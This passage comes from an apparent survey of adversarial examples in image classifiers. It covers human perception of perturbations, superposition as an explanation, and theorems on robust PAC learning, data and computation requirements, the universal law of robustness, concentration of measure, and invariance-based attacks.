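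Other studies tested whether people can guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image, including some images that look like television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that they often can. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell almost to chance when it controlled for the choice of images and labels, and attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. Guessing a machine's answer is a different task from naming an object, so these results don't refute those of Elsayed and colleagues, but they show that the apparent similarity between people and networks can depend heavily on the test.

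People are therefore somewhat sensitive to these perturbations, and some of the patterns are probably meaningful to both people and networks. But networks are much more sensitive. Nakkiran's ordinary attack made a network give a chosen wrong label 99.6% of the time with changes of 8 steps, whereas changes of 32 steps only made people somewhat more likely to err after a glance.

### What the patterns might be

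*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the fragile patterns because our eyesight is not sharp enough or we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these patterns are small ones that usually occur with larger ones people recognise. As evidence, it reports that adversarial examples computed on robust networks transfer better than those from ordinary networks.

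A more recent explanation concerns how networks store patterns. A layer of a network represents a picture as a list of d numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that d-dimensional space. If the network uses more than d features, their directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, with length 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

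aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the other features. This sum is interference, and it is normally small because an ordinary picture activates only a few features.

Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.04, half positively and half negatively. If a picture of a lorry activates ten of them at strength 1, their effects partly cancel and typically change the "cat" reading by about 0.13. An attacker who can shift all 1,000 by just 0.05, each in the direction that raises "cat", changes it by

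1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2,

twice the reading from a real cat of strength 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that such overlap is normal in widely used networks. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from its experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. It also suggests, from theory rather than experiments, that superposition could explain every adversarial phenomenon its researchers know of.

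Superposition fits Nakkiran's perturbations well, since the overlaps in one network need not match those in another. It doesn't so easily explain why a new network can learn to recognise real frogs by training on perturbed images of dogs. That would require different networks to arrange their features in similar ways, or the perturbations to also contain useful patterns.

The two explanations also differ on why robustness reduces accuracy. Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, so a network that avoids superposition has to drop some of them. A larger network could store more features without overlap, so it could in principle be both accurate and robust. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a larger network would not help, because the only feature that survives the attack is wrong 5% of the time.

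## What theorems say about learning to ignore small changes

No classifier can be both accurate and robust on the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented. A classifier for photographs probably can be both, since people come close. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known method still falls short of that: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right method yet. A failed experiment is consistent with all four, whereas a theorem can rule one out, though only for data that meet its conditions.

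### Whether a robust classifier can be learned

Learning theory usually starts from a fixed class of classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries or all networks of one design. The learner receives examples drawn at random from an unknown source and returns a classifier. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a class is learnable if, for any chosen margin, some number of examples will with high probability bring the learner's error rate within that margin of the best classifier in the class. That number may depend on the margin and the class, but it must work for every source.

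The number of examples this takes depends on the class's VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line on a sheet of paper can divide three points into two labeled groups in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but it cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so V is 3. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and an adjustable threshold, V is 3,073. A class that could produce any labels would fit any training set, so a good fit would not be evidence of accuracy on new examples. If V is finite and some classifier in the class makes no errors, about V/a examples are enough, and the learner only has to pick a classifier that fits them.

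In robust learning, the classifier must be right on every allowed version of a new example. The natural method, which adversarial training approximates, is to pick the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors under the worst allowed changes to the training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that any method that must return a classifier from the class, including this one, can fail however many training examples it gets. This holds even if the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfectly robust classifier.

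A small version of their construction uses 300 pictures of cats, no two of which an attacker could turn into the same picture. Each classifier in the class labels everything "cat" except at 100 blind spots, each within the attacker's reach of a different picture. No two classifiers share a blind spot, which keeps V at 1, because labeling two points in all four ways would require at least two classifiers with a blind spot at the same point. Now suppose only 200 of the 300 pictures ever occur. The classifier whose blind spots are all beside the other 100 is perfectly robust, but a learner that has seen 100 examples can't tell which of the remaining pictures never occur. Whichever classifier it picks from the class, on average at least 50 of the blind spots will be beside pictures that do occur, giving an average robust error of at least 25%. More examples would solve this version, but the full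 class combines versions of every size, so no fixed number of examples is always enough.

A majority vote among any three classifiers from the small version solves the problem. Since no two share a blind spot, at least two of the three answer "cat" at every point, so the vote is perfectly robust. The vote is not in the class, because every classifier there has 100 blind spots. Montasser and colleagues call a learner improper if it may return a classifier from outside the class. They proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed changes, some improper learner succeeds.

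Their guarantee required many examples, roughly V × V*/a. V* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension when points and classifiers swap roles. For linear classifiers V* is about as large as V, but for some classes it reaches 2^(V+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when V is 10.

Robust learning also doesn't require a finite VC dimension. If an attacker may turn any picture into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust, so one example is enough to learn which answer to give, even if the class has infinite VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) sets out a quantity that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. It is computed from a graph in which each node is a training set that some classifier in the class can label robustly. An edge joins two training sets that differ in only one example, if the two versions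 of that example have opposite labels and an attacker could turn both into the same picture. The quantity is hard to use because the graph can be infinite, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that a simpler one "remains elusive".

The 2022 paper also identifies a weakness of adversarial training, which considers the allowed changes only around the training pictures. For example, there could be many pairs of a cat and a dog, each with a blurry picture in between. In each pair, a coin toss has decided which animal the attacker can turn into the blurry picture. A learner given only the changes around its training pictures has to guess which animal the blurry picture came from in every pair it hasn't seen. A learner given the allowed changes for every picture could look this up and would need no training examples. With a pixel budget, everyone knows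 the allowed changes for every picture. Randomised smoothing makes some use of this, because it examines variations of each picture it classifies.

### The same number of examples, in the worst case

Before 2026, researchers had brought the number of training examples needed close to V/a only by giving the learner an advantage, such as testing it on changes of up to 8/255 but comparing it with the best classifier for changes of up to 9/255. In 2026, two independent papers reached V/a, up to a constant factor, without such an advantage. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* appeared slightly before Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the training set and combine their predictions by vote.

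Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses a majority vote of classifiers, one for every possible subset of the n training examples. The subsets are weighted as if each example were kept with probability one half, and each classifier is the one most robust on the examples kept. To estimate how the vote does on new examples, they leave out one example at a time and test the vote on it. q is the number of these n tests that the vote fails.

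1. Each of the q examples has an altered version that at least half the classifiers trained without it get wrong. Every classifier trained with it gets that version right, so an error there reveals that the example was left out.
2. Counting these errors shows that at least a sixteenth of all subsets produce a classifier with q/5 errors or more.
3. A classifier with a given pattern of q/5 errors can only come from a subset that omits those q/5 examples, and at most one subset in 2^(q/5) does. At least 2^(q/5)/16 different patterns must therefore occur.
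4. A class of VC dimension V can produce at most about (2.72q/V)^V patterns on q points. This grows much more slowly with q, and the two counts are compatible only if q is below 60V.

The robust error on a new example is therefore at most about 60V/n on average. For a linear classifier that separates two kinds of CIFAR-10 picture, 60V is about 184,000, and the collection has only 50,000 training pictures, so the guarantee is empty. An error of 1% would take 18 million pictures. Deep networks have larger VC dimensions still. (The matching guarantees for ordinary learning are just as empty for deep networks, which learn anyway, so this is no evidence that robust learning will fail.)

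The theorem also guarantees only that the learned classifier's robust accuracy will be close to that of the best classifier in the class. If the best network of some design reaches 75% robust accuracy, the guarantee is about 75%. Both methods assume a way to find the most robust classifier for a given training set, which nobody can do exactly for deep networks.

Learning to ignore small changes may require more computation than ordinary learning. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that relies on such a training procedure must call it V* times, however many examples it has. With V at 10, that could mean 2,047 training runs, whereas in ordinary learning a vote among three trained models is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether combining adversarially trained networks in a similar way helps their robustness carry over to new pictures.

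### When robustness does need more data

"The same number of examples" refers to the hardest source for each kind of learning, ordinary and robust. On an easy source, the numbers needed for the two kinds can differ greatly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a source where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example x is yθ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ for each value. The learner doesn't know θ, a fixed list of d numbers, each typically about 1 in size. With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, any single value of x is mostly noise. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a list of weights w, and labels new examples by the sign of w · x.

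Since w is θ plus leftover noise, the score of a new positive example averages about 10,000. With one training example the score's standard deviation is about 2,550, so it almost never has the wrong sign. But an attacker who changes every value by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, and the leftover noise makes those weights large. With n training examples and ε = 0.5, the attacker lowers it by about

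0.5 × 0.8 × √(1 + 25/n) × 10,000,

where 0.8 is the average size of a standard normal variable. For n = 1 this comes to about 20,300, twice the score.

| Training examples | Error on unaltered examples | Error under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 43% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.3% |
| 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples (times a constant), every learning method has a robust error of nearly one half, even with unlimited computation. When there are few examples, the noise in them keeps every entry of the learner's best estimate of θ close to zero. If no entry exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Given the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution. The same two changes defeat every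 learner trained on those examples, so perturbations in this model transfer even between learners with completely different designs.

The √d growth depends on how the noise σ and the attacker's budget change with d. The number of training examples needed for robustness grows with σ², and Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about the most noise at which one training example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The budget has to stay the same as d grows. If it is below about d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.025 in the example, one training example is enough for robustness too.

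The kind of data also matters. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and the classes differ in how often each value is +1. A change smaller than 1 can't alter a sign, so a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs only one training example to be accurate on both original and changed inputs. MNIST digits nearly fit this model because most of their pixels are either ink or blank paper. Adding a rounding layer to a network, with no other change to its design or training, gave close to the best robustness then known on MNIST for changes of 0.1, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

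The team's experiments fit the theory. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified essentially all its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test pictures. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did. The later gains from synthetic pictures also fit the theory. But lack of data doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy near 90% even with unlimited perfect data.

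### Tasks that take too much computation

A learner with unlimited time needs few examples. It can list every candidate classifier and discard those that fail under attack on the training set. Each example removes a share of the bad candidates, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2^1000 candidates, one of them perfect, about 6,600 examples would probably eliminate every one whose robust error is above 10%, but no computer could check that many candidates.

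Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task in which a broad family of algorithms cannot efficiently learn a robust classifier. In nearly every direction, the data look like normally distributed noise. In a few hidden directions, the two classes form separate clusters, but their mean, variance and many higher moments match those of the noise. Someone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes by a wide margin, which gives a classifier that withstands large changes. Without that knowledge, the directions have to be searched for, and trying one far from the hidden ones gives no hint of where they are because the data there look like pure noise. The search is long because a space of many dimensions has exponentially many directions nearly at right angles to each other.

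Ordinary learning is still easy in this task, and a linear classifier is enough. A single faint feature that reveals the label would have this effect, because an ordinary learner can rely on it but an attacker can erase it.

The proof covers algorithms that use only averages over the data, not individual examples. Gradient descent is one, because each step uses an average gradient. Such an algorithm needs exponentially many averages to learn robustly, even if each average is exponentially precise. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction to averages. They built a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, even though a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves.

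Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that photographs contain hidden patterns like these. The first paper claims only that computational limits could be the cause. People's eyesight is good evidence that a robust classifier of photographs exists, but weaker evidence of how quickly a learner could find one, because evolution shaped human vision over a very long time before any individual began to learn.

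Computationally hard problems can also help defenders. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning problem and a classifier for which an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find adversarial examples than one with unlimited power. Cryptography protects messages in the same way, since a key exists but an attacker can't find it in time.

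### How large a robust network has to be

Mądry and colleagues found experimentally that robust networks need to be large. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem that may explain part of this. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a network's output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in its input. If the output is +1 for a cat and L is 1, an attacker must change the input by at least 1 to bring the output down to 0. If L is 10, a change of 0.1 may be enough.

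Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d values each. The theorem, as *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates it, gives

L ≳ √(nd/p),

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and how closely the network fits. For L to stay near 1, p has to be about nd. Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters, so a smooth fit takes d times as many.

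| Training set | Examples (n) | Values per picture (d) | nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 193 billion |

The theorem assumes that the data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, under which a function that changes slowly is almost constant over most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) writes it as

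P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / 2cL² ),

where f is any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L, and c is a constant that belongs to the data. Normally distributed data satisfy it.

To fit noisy labels, f must deviate from its average in the right direction at all n examples. For one fixed function, the chance of this is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters effectively contains about exp(p) different functions. We can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the theorem.

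The table is a rough guide at best. The theorem applies only if the labels contain some randomness and the network fits them more closely than that randomness allows, which means that it has memorised some noise. The theorem also assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which real photographs may not. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* proves only that L is at least about √(n/p) for a network, which no longer implies a need for d times as many parameters. Its lower bound on L for any fitting method is n^(1/d), which is only 1.0035 for CIFAR-10 and so restricts L very little.

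Later papers have generalized the theorem in other ways. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers models with several outputs and data from different sources. In these theorems, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and an ordinary network can have more than enough parameters and still fail on every picture under attack.

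### Whether any error means that errors are everywhere

When inputs have many dimensions, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 1% can still be vulnerable to small changes in most inputs. The reason is geometric and doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

Suppose the data are normally distributed around a centre, with standard deviation σ for each of d = 3,072 values. A typical point is then about σ√d ≈ 55σ from the centre. Suppose also that the classifier misclassifies the 1% of points that lie farthest in one particular direction. This region starts 2.33σ from the centre in that direction. Half of all points lie on the same side of the centre as the errors, so an attacker needs to move them by at most 2.33σ, about 4% of their typical distance from the centre.

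A region with a flat boundary is the best case for the defender. If such a region contains 1% of normally distributed data, half of all points lie within a certain distance of it. By a classical theorem, at least half of all points lie within that same distance of any other region containing 1% of the data. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. The same fact about flat boundaries gives randomised smoothing its guarantee, but here it limits the defender.

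| Ordinary error rate | At least half of all points have an error within | Share of a typical point's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 5.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 10.8% |

Reducing the error rate ten-million-fold therefore moves the nearest error less than three times as far away.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar bound for classifiers that distinguish points on two concentric spheres. For every model, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed. But Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out that this task has an easy robust solution: measuring each point's distance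 from the centre. Such a classifier makes no errors, so the bound doesn't limit its robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general result, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises. As the number of dimensions grows, the probability that a random input is either misclassified or close to an adversarial example approaches 1. The result requires the density of each class to stay below a fixed limit, which real pictures probably exceed. If they filled only half the range in each of 3,072 independent directions, their density would be 2^3072 times that of evenly spread data.

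The simple version with normally distributed data also assumes that each value varies independently, but neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be bright or dark together. Suppose pictures differ in overall brightness, with all 3,072 values rising or falling together by a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation along that direction is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. If a classifier gets only the brightest 1% of pictures wrong, a picture of average brightness is 2.33 × 5.5 ≈ 13 from the nearest error, or about 59 brightness steps per colour value. A classifier of real pictures could therefore make errors even though most pictures have no error close to them.

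Human vision provides another argument against blaming geometry. A 2018 paper by Fawzi and colleagues assumed that pictures come from a smooth function of normally distributed numbers, and concluded that no classifier can be robust. Schmidt and colleagues object that this bound on robustness would apply equally to human vision, so it can't explain why networks fail on pictures that people find easy. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn conclude that for real pictures the function is probably far from smooth, which would make the bound too weak to matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* also argues that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

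The assumption holds exactly in one setting, noisy copies of pictures, because the experimenter adds normally distributed noise to them. Ford and colleagues applied the argument to such copies in 2019. If a network misclassifies 1% of the copies of a picture at σ = 0.1, then at least half of the copies are within a distance of 0.233 of a picture it misclassifies. That distance is about one brightness step per colour value if the change is spread evenly, and the noise typically moves a picture 24 times as far. A network can therefore resist small changes to noisy pictures only if it misclassifies extremely few noisy pictures.

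If pictures do occupy only a small part of the space, an attacker can also move a picture off that part. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider data that lie on a thin surface in a high-dimensional space, like a sheet of paper in a room. A classifier can learn to divide the sheet correctly and still be wrong just above or below it, where it has seen no examples. A sheet in a room has only one direction leading off it, but a 50-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space has 3,022. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that adversarial training covers the region around such a surface inefficiently, because it protects a small ball around each training example and covering the whole region takes a great many balls.

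### Ignoring changes that matter

Robust risk assumes that no allowed change alters what a picture shows. If an allowed change does alter it, a classifier can be robust and wrong. In Goodfellow's MNIST examples, a 4 and a 9 were 2.83 apart in the ℓ2 norm. A classifier proven to label every image within 3 of that 4 as a "4" must therefore mislabel the 9. Even a guarantee of 1.5 around both digits is impossible if each is labeled correctly, because the two regions overlap around the midpoint between the digits.

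*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that makes small changes to a picture, altering what it shows but not the model's answer. The attack worked on the leading adversarially trained models and on models with proofs of robustness. The latter provably ignored changes that led people to give the picture a different label. Defences against ordinary perturbations made models more vulnerable to this attack.

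They attribute the fault to features that predict the label in standard datasets but are too robust, like a tennis ball that a classifier might use to recognise dogs.

Measuring clean accuracy won't reveal the fault if every dog in the test set appears with a ball and no cat does. Robust accuracy won't reveal it either, because the altered pictures keep their original labels. To find the fault, a tester has to ask people what each altered picture now shows, and small perturbation budgets were supposed to make that work unnecessary.
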